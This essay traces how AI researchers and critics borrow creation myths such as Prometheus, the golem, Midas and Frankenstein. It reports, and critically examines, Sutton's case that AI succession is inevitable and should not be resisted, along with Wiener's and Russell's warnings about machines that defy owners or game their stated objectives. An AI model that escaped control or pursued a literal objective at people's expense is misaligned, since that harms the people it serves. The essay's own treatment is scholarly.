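# Myths of creation and hubris in how AI researchers describe their work

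## The stories and what it means to frame research with them

In a creation story, someone makes a being or takes hold of a power, and has to live with the result. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed such stories for about as long as the field has existed. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called his 1964 book on the subject *God & Golem, Inc.* Critics of AI, journalists and lawmakers draw on the same few stories. Many involve hubris, meaning excessive pride that harms the person who acts on it or, in looser modern use, ambition that exceeds what a person understands or can control.

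Researchers disagree about whether borrowing these stories is useful. Some think the stories usefully warn about machines that do exactly what their owners ask. Others think the stories spread fears with no basis in the technology, or flatter the people who tell them, since anyone who compares himself to Prometheus is also claiming to have something as powerful as fire. Part of the problem is that people on every side talk as though the stories shared a moral, when their morals differ.

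### Prometheus and Pandora

The oldest surviving version of the Prometheus myth comes from the Greek poet Hesiod, who wrote around 700 BCE. As *It's Promethean, Man!* (Terrill, 2022) retells it, the Titan Prometheus tricks Zeus at a sacrifice by offering him a portion of an ox that turns out to be bones under a layer of fat, and Zeus retaliates by hiding fire from humankind. Prometheus steals it back in a hollow fennel stalk. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, Zeus tells him the fire will be "a great plague to you yourself and to men that shall be".

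Zeus carries this out by having a woman made. In Hesiod's account, the smith god Hephaestus moulds Pandora out of clay, the other gods dress her, and Hermes puts lies and a deceitful nature inside her. Prometheus has warned his brother Epimetheus never to accept a gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus forgets, takes her in, and understands only once the evil thing is his. Pandora lifts the lid of a great jar (the "box" is a Renaissance translator's mistake), releasing across the world troubles that people had lived without until then. Only Hope stays behind, under the rim.

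The harm in the Prometheus myth comes from a god's revenge and from a man who ignores good advice, not from the fire. Pandora, however, is a manufactured being, which Falk (2025) emphasizes in *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries*. He interprets the stolen fire as the gods' power of creation, the same fire Hephaestus uses to make Pandora, so humans who have it might make intelligent beings themselves. He therefore considers the Prometheus myth the most relevant one for AI.

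*Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, treats the same theft much more sympathetically, though its characters still accuse Prometheus of doing wrong. It opens with Power, one of Zeus's enforcers, saying that Prometheus "purloined" (in the translation on Theoi) fire, the source of all arts, and gave it to mortals. Prometheus spends much of the play defending himself. He lists writing, building, mathematics, ships and medicine among his gifts, and concludes that "every art possessed by man comes from Prometheus". He also says he stopped mortals from foreseeing their deaths by planting "blind hopes" in them. The Chorus calls this a great benefit, but a few lines later, in Smyth's 1922 translation, it asks him if he doesn't see that he has done wrong.

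Later writers have invoked Prometheus both as praise and as a warning, so a reader can't tell from the adjective "Promethean" alone which is meant. Falk records that Voltaire praised Jacques de Vaucanson, the eighteenth-century builder of mechanical musicians, as a "rival of Prometheus". The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* sums up the medieval legends of talking bronze heads as lessons against "Promethean hubris".

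### Servants that obey and wishes that come true

In the legend of the golem of Prague, Rabbi Judah Loew, a real scholar who died in 1609, shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life with a holy name. The golem does heavy work and, in some versions, protects the city's Jews from mobs and false accusations. The rabbi removes the name before each Sabbath so that the golem can rest. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild until he removes the name and it falls lifeless. This version does not condemn the making of the golem, since the purpose is good and the maker is a holy man who forgets a routine task once.

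In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a pupil enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath while his master is out. When the tub is full, the pupil can't remember the word that stops the spell, so he splits the broom with an axe, which leaves two brooms fetching water. The master comes home and ends the spell by speaking a sentence.

King Midas, in Ovid's telling, earns a wish from the god Bacchus and asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His food and wine turn to gold too. He begs for release, and the god tells him to wash in a river. In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 short story "The Monkey's Paw", an English couple get three wishes from a dried paw. They wish for two hundred pounds. The next day a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed their son, and offers two hundred pounds in compensation. The mother wishes the son alive again,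 something starts knocking at the door, and the father uses the last wish before she can open it.

These are stories of literal obedience, in which a servant or a spell does what someone asked and the asker suffers for it. They differ in ways that matter when an engineer borrows them. The apprentice gives a sensible order but has no way to stop what it starts. Midas words his wish too broadly. The couple with the paw ignore a soldier who told them to burn it, and they wish for an exact sum, which they get. Their other mistake is that they don't specify how the money should arrive.

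Falk retells a related medieval story that the historian William of Malmesbury wrote down in the 1120s. Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II, casts a bronze head that answers yes or no. He asks whether he will die before he sings mass in Jerusalem, and the head answers no. He stays away from the city, but then he sings mass in a Roman church that people call "Jerusalem" for short, falls ill and dies, so the answer was true but didn't help him.

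### Frankenstein, the novel and the myth

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a body from dead parts, brings it to life, and runs from the room in disgust. Left alone, the creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family. He approaches them hoping for friendship, but they drive him away. He kills Victor's young brother, then offers to leave humanity in peace if Victor will make him a companion. Victor begins one but tears it apart. The creature kills Victor's closest friend and later Victor's bride. Victor pursues him into the Arctic and dies there.

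Readers have never agreed on what Victor did wrong. His last words are ambivalent, since he advises the explorer who rescued him to avoid ambition and then says that someone else may succeed where he failed. On one common reading, his crime is deserting the creature rather than making it. Oancea (2025), in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?*, puts more weight on the making. She compares Victor with Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid who prays to Venus and gets a living wife out of an ivory statue. Victor, by contrast, asks no one for permission or help. She argues that the creature seems monstrous largely because a man made it, and that audiences expect such pride to be punished. She also suggests that people become afraid when the maker loses control. These two explanations are separate, since a maker with divine permission could still lose control of what he made.

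The Frankenstein myth is the popular tale in which a mad scientist plays God and loses control of a monster. It owes as much to the stage and cinema as to Shelley. In the 1931 film the creature cannot speak and has a criminal's brain, so his violence has a different cause than in the book. Terrill points out that far more people probably know a retelling than have read the novel, and that the creature may be flesh or machine, a single creature or an army. (He uses "Frankenstein myth" more broadly and counts the novel as one telling of it.) Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their masters. Isaac Asimov, who wrote robot stories partly in protest at this plot, called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex".

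| Story | The maker's fault | How harm follows | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus and Pandora, in Hesiod | Deceiving Zeus and taking what he had hidden; Epimetheus ignores a warning | Zeus punishes everyone through a manufactured gift | Respect the limit; refuse gifts from an enemy |
| *Prometheus Bound* | Defying Zeus out of too much care for mortals | Zeus tortures the giver, while mortals gain | Moderation, or a less tyrannical Zeus |
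| Golem of Prague | Forgetting to switch it off | A strong servant carries on without supervision | Keep a way of stopping it, and use it on schedule |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Starting a power he cannot stop | The broom goes on obeying | Learn the stopping word first, or wait for the master |
| King Midas | Wishing in words that cover too much | He gets exactly what he asked for | Think the wish through; make sure it is reversible |
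| "The Monkey's Paw" | Wishing despite a warning, and leaving the means open | The wish comes true by a terrible route | Leave it alone |
| *Frankenstein*, the novel | Making the creature in secret, or deserting him | Rejection turns him violent | Care for what you make, or don't make it |
| The Frankenstein myth | Playing God | The monster revolts | Abandon the research, or keep the creature under control |

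Some of the remedies these stories suggest contradict each other. Someone who learns from Hesiod to leave fire alone doesn't need the golem story's lesson about switching a creation off, and a maker who keeps his creature under permanent control is not obviously doing what Shelley's creature asks for.

### Metaphor, myth and frame

*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal *AI & Society*, quotes a passage in which George Eliot makes fun of how much can depend on the choice of metaphor. A schoolmaster who thinks of classics and geometry as ploughs and harrows for the mind will prescribe more of both. Eliot observes that if we call the brain an intellectual stomach instead, the comparison to ploughs and harrows no longer settles what to teach.

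Literary scholars use "myth" to mean a story that circulates in many versions and that people use to make sense of their lives, not a falsehood, as in everyday speech. Terrill adopts the view that a myth is whatever stays more or less constant across the tellings. Falk uses the word in the literary sense when he calls AI a "mythical technology", and he adds that he does not mean it is a lie. He suspects that investors believe general AI will arrive soon partly because the idea is so old and familiar.

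A frame presents a matter in a way that makes some causes, dangers and remedies stand out over others. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) observes that narratives can determine what is salient about a technology. For example, calling a language model a golem is a metaphor that draws on a myth, the Prague legend. The metaphor works as a frame if it leads listeners to ask first about the off switch and not to think of asking whether the golem has been treated fairly. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses a related term from the sociologist Sheila Jasanoff, "sociotechnical imaginaries", for visions of risk and progress that have become established in institutions, where they steer agendas and funding.

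### What researchers use the stories for

The simplest way to use these stories is to name a project after them. In 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, proposed the name Golem for a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Meta calls one of its data centres Prometheus. A name is weak evidence of what the builders believe, but it shows which stories they expect other people to recognise.

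A story has to do more when it illustrates an argument. Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw" and the apprentice's broom to explain why a machine that pursues a goal literally is dangerous, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, speaks of the "King Midas problem". A reader can check such a use by removing the story and seeing whether the argument still stands, and here it does. *Echoes of myth and magic* quotes the psychologist William James, who made a similar point without magic in 1879 when he wrote that a locomotive will run through an open drawbridge as cheerfully as to any other destination, because matter has no ideals to pursue.

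Researchers also use stories to describe themselves. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said that he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work" after reading Asimov's robot story "Runaround" in 1942. *Echoes of myth and magic* takes the remark from a newspaper tribute to Asimov published fifty years later. People tend to remember generously in tributes, so the remark is better evidence of how Minsky liked to describe his life than of what led him to his work.

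The remaining use is to answer critics, usually by classing a worry as an old tale. An opinion column in City AM, *Malevolent superintelligence?*, criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The column dismisses this scenario as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The two are alike, but that doesn't make the scenario impossible. The comparison also fits poorly with the column's other complaint, that Bostrom expects machines to be hostile, because the broom in the story isn't hostile. Bryson and Kime's *Just an Artifact* replies more carefully, without any myth. It calls the fear of robot conquest exaggerated and traces it to confusion about ethics, but grants that AI poses real threats of the kind factories and weapons pose.

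### How a story could have effects

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held four workshops on AI narratives in 2017 and 2018, with more than 150 experts. The Royal Society's write-up describes stories as influencing the research, funding, reception and regulation of AI. It is a record of expert discussion and is not presented as a systematic review, so these influences are best treated as possible effects to investigate. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge scholars, published a typology of such influences in 2019.

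One way stories can affect research is by shaping developers' aims, and Minsky's remark is an example. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most AI stories come from young white men writing for other young white men, and that this directly influences researchers and their work. The workshop participants also raised a slower effect, in which stories influence who enters the profession.

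Stories also affect research through public acceptance. The Royal Society gives nuclear power as a precedent. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and opponents were still using the phrase against the industry decades later. Fear also had effects, which some participants thought were partly good because fear pushed engineers to build safety into their working culture.

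For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. The hope of dominance through smarter weapons, for example, is paired with the fear of an uprising in which computers become more powerful than people. Of the respondents, 44% had heard of the uprising idea and 30% thought it likely to come true. Yet when 622 respondents described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and every title they gave was a film or a television series. If Hesiod's and Goethe's stories reach the public, they probably do so through film and television. The survey cannot show that a story produced anyone's belief, because that would take an experiment that varies the story.

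The last route is regulation. Lawmakers may respond to a story because it resonates with voters or because they believe it themselves, and the Royal Society warns that either can lead to rules that stifle useful work or to time wasted on unnecessary regulation. False hopes can also do damage by persuading governments to leave a sector alone. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), Boine argues that a framing makes some policies feel natural and others naive. Her main example is the "AI Cold War" between the United States and China, a phrase that made export controls look necessary and cooperation on safety look foolish. Following the investor Kai-Fu Lee, she traces part of the rivalry to a Go match in May 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

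Two months is very little time to write a national plan, and Boine herself notes that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, starting with Canada. The American reaction is better evidence for her claim, since a congressional commission cited the Go match in its 2021 report and recommended large subsidies for chip-making, which Congress passed the following year. All of this concerns a historical analogy. Her introduction also describes the golem and Frankenstein as long-standing influences on how societies think about intelligent machines, but that claim is much looser than the one about the Cold War.

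## The view that making minds is a worthy calling

Some researchers accept the role of creator and think it is a good one. They say that building a thinking machine is close to things people already do with a clear conscience, above all having children, and that anyone who succeeds should be proud. If they are right, much of the talk about hubris in AI is misplaced, because the builder hasn't overstepped any limit.

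### Turing and the theologians

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of this case in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed his test of machine intelligence. He answered a series of objections to the idea that machines could think. According to the first, a theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul. God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

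Turing rejected every part of this but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power, because God could give an elephant a soul if He saw fit, presumably along with a mutation that gave it a brain good enough to serve that soul. God could likewise give a soul to a suitable machine. Turing concluded that an engineer who builds one is no more "irreverently usurping His power of creating souls" than parents are when they have a child, since both provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

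In Turing's reply, the engineer only builds the machine, and God decides whether to give it a soul. The engineer therefore does not commit the maker's offence in the popular Frankenstein myth, which is to take over something that belongs to God. This answers only the charge of usurpation. Having a child is no sin, but people can still have one recklessly or treat it badly, and Turing's comparison with having children leaves both possibilities open for machines.

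It's also unclear how much of this Turing meant. Straight afterwards he called it "mere speculation" and said that theological arguments didn't impress him much, whatever they supported. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, remembered him reading passages of the paper aloud, always with a smile. Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, thought Turing had written it as "propaganda", to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour.

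Later readers, both those who share Turing's view and those who reject it, have treated the passage more solemnly. The historian George Dyson took the title of his book *Turing's Cathedral* from it, and in Big Think's *Alan Turing's Answer to the Critics of the Future* he compares the world's computers to a cathedral that thousands of anonymous people build over centuries. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the theological objection and complains that Turing dismissed it too quickly.

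Turing gave even less time to people who were simply afraid. He imagined them saying that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He didn't think this deserved a refutation and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. That is a fair reply if the question is whether machines can think, since something dreadful can still be possible. But someone who dreads the consequences may really be asking whether to build the machines, and Turing's joke doesn't address that question.

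### The rabbi's descendants

In a footnote to *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle reported that Marvin Minsky, Gerald Sussman and Joel Moses, all researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had grown up with a family tradition of descent from Rabbi Loew, the legendary maker of the golem. Moses told her that other American scientists, including Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, had also believed they were his descendants. In *Robots and Golems* (Tamplin, Miller and Boyarin, 1990), a discussion on an email list for humanities scholars, Tamplin quoted Turkle's footnote and asked whether anyone had substantiated the claims, or whether computer science was just "appropriating" a mythology.

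Loew could have real descendants, but storytellers attached the golem to him only from the seventeenth or eighteenth century, according to Collet (2008) in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*. Collet adds that early in the twentieth century a Polish rabbi, Judel Rosenberg, published forged documents crediting Loew with miracles. The New Atlantis (2013) also dates the full development of the familiar Prague version to the twentieth century. A family could therefore have remembered Loew as an ancestor for many generations before anyone thought he had made a golem.

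Wiener's case suggests how such traditions change in the retelling. According to Collet, the ancestor his family talked about was the medieval philosopher Maimonides. Wiener learned of this only at fifteen, when a teacher mentioned it to his father, and he also learned then that he was Jewish, which his parents had hidden from him. Later he liked to present himself as a *spiritual* descendant of Loew. By the time Moses told the story to Turkle, the distinction between spiritual and literal descent seems to have been lost.

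The tradition is therefore shaky as genealogy, but it is better evidence of attitude, because people repeat family legends they find flattering. By Collet's account, Theodore von Kármán, the Hungarian-born scientist who advised the young von Neumann on his studies, was very proud of descending from Loew and considered him the first genius of applied mathematics. The Prague legend suits this pride because the maker in it is holy and means well.

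An older golem story would suit this view less well. In a version that Collet takes from Gershom Scholem, the prophet Jeremiah and his son study a mystical book for three years and then make a man by combining letters of the alphabet. The man bears the words "The Lord God is truth", and with a knife he scrapes away one letter, which turns "truth" into "dead". When they ask why, he says that people will now say there is no God in the world apart from the two of them. Jeremiah and his son unmake him. Turing said that builders don't usurp anything, but the danger in this story is what other people will conclude about the builders, and the builders' modesty can't prevent that.

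Minsky also drew on a story with a warning in it, Asimov's "Runaround." The robot in the story runs in circles on Mercury because an order and its instinct for self-preservation exactly balance, and the delay nearly kills two men. Minsky said he took from it the question of how a robot would think. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) argues more generally that Frankenstein stories tell people not to build the creature while showing how thrilling it would be, and that builders remember the thrill. The essay gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, an idea that comes from *Snow Crash*, a novel in which the metaverse is a miserable place. The example shows that a dark story can inspire an ambition, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

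### Names taken from myth

The computer that Scholem named in 1965 is unusual because he explained the name at length. Chaim Pekeris, who built the machine, accepted the name Golem on condition that Scholem give the inaugural speech, which Collet summarizes. Scholem described von Neumann and Wiener as Loew's spiritual descendants and credited them with contributing more than anyone to the magic that had produced the modern golem. He compared the 22 Hebrew letters that animated the old golem with the zeros and ones that ran the new one, and judged both golems sadly deficient in speech and spontaneous intelligence. He ended by hoping that the new golem wouldn't escape its maker and cause destruction, or, as Jewish Museum Berlin's *The Golem Lives On* puts it, that it would remain peaceful.

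So the name expressed both admiration and a warning, and both came from Scholem, a historian of mysticism. We can't tell from it what Pekeris believed, only that he wanted Scholem to explain it.

Companies still choose names like this. Meta has a data centre called Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI company is called Project Prometheus, and Anthropic has named models Mythos and Fable. Like the adjective "Promethean", the name Prometheus doesn't show whether the people who picked it were thinking of the gift of fire, the theft, or the eagle that ate his liver. It's even harder to infer anything from Mythos and Fable, which are words for kinds of story and don't refer to any particular maker. A name is also poor evidence of what the hundreds of employees who had no part in choosing it think.

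### Children who take over

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his book *Mind Children* (1988) on the comparison with parenthood that Turing had made in passing. He predicted that intelligent machines would carry human culture forward without human genes. He thought of them as our offspring, who would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. He also described how a person might move their mind into a machine and go with them. Turing had used the comparison to argue that making a mind is permissible, and Moravec added that the machines would be humanity's heirs and that people should accept being replaced by them.

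Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, has made a fuller case recently. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that "succession" to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
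2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the most doubtful, and Sutton gives little support for it. The cleverest people don't reliably end up in charge, so this step depends on machines being much further ahead of us than one person is ahead of another, or on their wanting power.

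Succession could be terrible even if it is inevitable, and Sutton himself says that some possible outcomes are bad. He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a great success in that effort. He also thinks humanity's record so far is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. For his grandest reason, he takes the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He says that plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers will understand intelligence and be able to improve it on purpose. In his view, we can choose whether to regard such beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

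It is easy to write a history of this kind that leads to any chosen outcome. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the critic HP LaLancette made this point in 2007 against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had plotted milestones from the Big Bang onwards to show progress speeding up towards superhuman intelligence. LaLancette replaced Kurzweil's milestones with the digestive tract and the sphincter, and concluded that the universe would end up as one giant toilet brush. Sutton isn't extrapolating a curve, so the parody applies less to him. But he has also picked out the stages that lead to his own field, and a sequence of stages doesn't show that the next one is good.

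Patel's main objection was that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human too, he said, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power. Similarly, a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar and wanted change should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer. Patel also used the comparison with children to argue against Sutton. Good parents don't plan their children's careers, he said, but they try to give them sound values, and developers could likewise try to make AI systems honest and unwilling to help with harmful requests.

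Sutton asked in reply whether there are any universal values, but he agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable and added that change should be voluntary. It's hard to see how this fits with the rest of his argument, because if succession will happen whatever anyone wants, people who don't want it can't refuse. The talk of design also causes trouble, because a designer who understands how intelligence works would have less excuse for how a mind turns out than parents have for their children, whom they didn't design.

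Sutton has held this position for several years and before different audiences. In a 2022 keynote reported by Amii, the Alberta research institute he advises, he described the goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. The words "or become" make the prospect less bleak than Moravec's image of fading parents, since some of the successors might be us. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's more moral argument that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical and that people shouldn't resist their rise. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also draws a political conclusion in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized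 control" of AI regulation based on fear*, where he argues for decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

### "Technically sweet"

Another explanation for building something dangerous is that the problem was irresistible. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave this explanation in 1954 at a hearing about his security clearance. He testified that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but he said that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

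Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked him how he could work on a potentially dangerous technology, according to a 2023 *New York Times* report repeated in The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs comments on the report in *'The Godfather of AI' Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* and calls this way of thinking the "Oppenheimer Principle".

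The remark can be an explanation, a confession or an excuse, depending on how the speaker uses it. It is plausible as an explanation, because hard problems with elegant solutions do attract scientists. It becomes a confession if the speaker adds that the attraction wasn't a good enough reason. Oppenheimer's wording leans towards excuse, since saying "you" go ahead and do it suggests that anybody would. Hinton gave the line to people who wanted a justification, but it only explains why he wanted to do the work, not whether he should have. Sutton, by contrast, thinks the work is good.

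By 2023 Hinton had stopped defending his work by saying how sweet it was. He told the *Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Because he calls it an excuse himself, the remark is closer to a confession. It is also about how much difference he made, whereas sweetness was about his motive. The excuse is weaker for Hinton than for most people, because he kept working on neural networks through years when much of the field had given up on them. Sutton relies on a similar idea when he calls succession inevitable. He invites people to be proud of it, but if nobody could have prevented it, credit is as hard to assign as blame.

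Hinton changed his mind mainly because he came to expect AI more intelligent than people sooner than he once had. He had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as TechPowerUp (2023) quotes him. A sweet problem is easier to pursue when the danger seems generations away, so his old answer may have been easier to give than it seems. He later told the interviewer Vassilis Galanos that he wanted people to understand "there really was an existential threat", even if a longer-term one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports him saying that the new beings will soon be much smarter than us. Sutton expects much the same but welcomes it.

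### Religious hope and rival motives

Two scholars have argued that the hopes of writers like Moravec are religious hopes expressed in technical terms. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced the Western enthusiasm for invention back to medieval monks who hoped that the useful arts would help restore the perfection Adam had lost, and he saw AI as a continuation of that hope. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in his work on what he calls "Apocalyptic AI". In both he found dissatisfaction with the present world and an expectation that a better one will soon replace it, where people will live in new bodies.

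*Echoes of myth and magic* quotes a 1997 post on a message board for Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The post's author traced their vision back to the prophet Isaiah, who foretold a new Jerusalem where anyone who died at a hundred would count as a mere youth. The essay also cites Geraci's claim that when people in AI write fiction, they usually want to win converts. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, is at least a partial exception. He wrote a story about a robot and a baby that shows how hard it is to stop people from treating machines as human.

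Noble and Geraci's argument is a reason to be less confident in Moravec's predictions, because people who badly want to escape death have a motive to believe that the technology will arrive in time for them, whatever the evidence. It doesn't show that he was wrong, since a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a related complaint in 1981, in a line that *Echoes of myth and magic* uses as its epigraph. He said he and his colleagues had believed in robots for so long that they couldn't help "hastening their arrival with magic incantations".

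A cruder suspicion is that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. The applied mathematician James Lighthill raised it in his 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, a report so critical that it contributed to funding cuts. He mentioned a theory that men labour at creative work of all kinds for this reason, and remarked that building robots would then be the ideal compensation, but he admitted that the theory was highly uncertain. Collet develops a more serious version. She points out that in myths of artificial creatures a man makes the being alone. When Wiener wrote that man makes man in his own image, she says, he forgot that this normally takes a woman as well. She thinks that Wiener and von Neumann were pursuing a fantasy of giving birth to themselves.

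Her own material makes this hard to accept in Wiener's case. She says that he never really believed machines would have an intelligence of their own. When he applied a creation myth to his own life, he compared himself to Galatea, the statue, and his father to Pygmalion, her sculptor. Leo Wiener had taught him at home, terrified him over mistakes, and then published an article saying that the boy wasn't specially gifted, only trained differently. Wiener said that his failures were his own and his successes were his father's.

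The broader reply to these critics is that they generalize from a few people. *Echoes of myth and magic*, which is itself full of religious parallels, warns that speaking of AI researchers, or even transhumanists, as "one single unified front" is misleading. Geraci's main examples come from popular books, where writers can include cosmic speculation that they would leave out of a technical paper. People outside the field have also supplied some of the mythology. A journalist at Fortune (2024) cast Hinton as "both Prometheus and Cassandra", and Scholem named Pekeris's computer. Even the field's most honoured figures disagree about what they have made. When Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, did "not quite agree", according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

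## The view that the stories are useful warnings

Some researchers care less about whether anyone is entitled to build a thinking machine than about whether it will do what its owner meant. They read stories of literal obedience, such as the Midas myth, as descriptions of an engineering fault. In their view, the harm comes from what an engineer meant but left out of the stated goal, so Midas's greed hardly matters.

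### Wiener and literal-minded magic

In 1949 the *New York Times* asked Norbert Wiener for an article on what the machine age would be like. His second draft cited "The Monkey's Paw" and predicted that machines would do what people asked "and not what we ought to ask them to do" (quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*). The *Times* never ran the article. According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), it sat in an archive at MIT until an independent scholar found it in December 2012, so it can hardly have influenced later researchers.

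In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used the sorcerer's apprentice to warn that a machine can act too fast for its owner to stop it in time. Even if the boy could have found the stopping spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he reached the right page. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't yet know that he should press it. For example, a bottle factory that runs for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

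Wiener's other example, which has little to do with speed, is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. He expected that such machines might one day exist. Because nobody could train one on real nuclear wars, its programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they can't easily interrupt, they should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

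Wiener put the general idea most plainly in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he wrote that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and gives you what you ask for whether or not you should have asked for it.

Not all of Wiener's stories fit this description. Both the article and the book include the *Arabian Nights* tale in which a fisherman frees a jinni from a jar. The jinni has vowed to kill whoever releases him, and the fisherman survives only by flattering him into climbing back in. This jinni is hostile rather than literal-minded. The 1949 draft also mixed the two ideas. In a passage that Vice quotes, Wiener warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance, and that people have no reason to expect genies to be friendly. In 1960 he added that clever Greek slaves must often have ended up controlling their duller Roman owners.

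Wiener gave two warnings, one about machines that obey too exactly and one about machines that stop obeying, and he drew on the same few tales for both. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, also combined them, opening with the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as two examples of the same old fear. Engineers need to distinguish the two problems, because more careful instructions might help with the first but would do nothing about the second.

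### Good's remark and the King Midas problem

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the best-known case for paying attention to fiction. In his 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine", he argued that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

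Good had his own argument for expecting such machines, and he credited fiction only with raising a question that his colleagues neglected. A story is poor evidence that a machine will misbehave, but it can prompt someone to ask what would happen if one did.

Stuart Russell's King Midas problem restates the careless wish as a problem of optimization. His clearest short statement of it appears in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI systems pursue their operators' goals. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the talk. Russell describes a system that controls *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them. He says that the system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and that the result may be very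 bad if people care about one of those variables.

For Midas, the quantity of gold is one of the *k* variables and his supper is one of the others. The word "often" matters because an optimizer pushes a neglected variable to an extreme only if that helps with something in its objective. Midas's wish also leaves out the weather, but the weather stays the same because changing it wouldn't produce gold. He loses his supper because he can turn it into gold.

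Russell's remedy, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask. Bacchus, by contrast, grants Midas's wish without asking whether he has considered that his food will also turn to gold.

### The broom as a program

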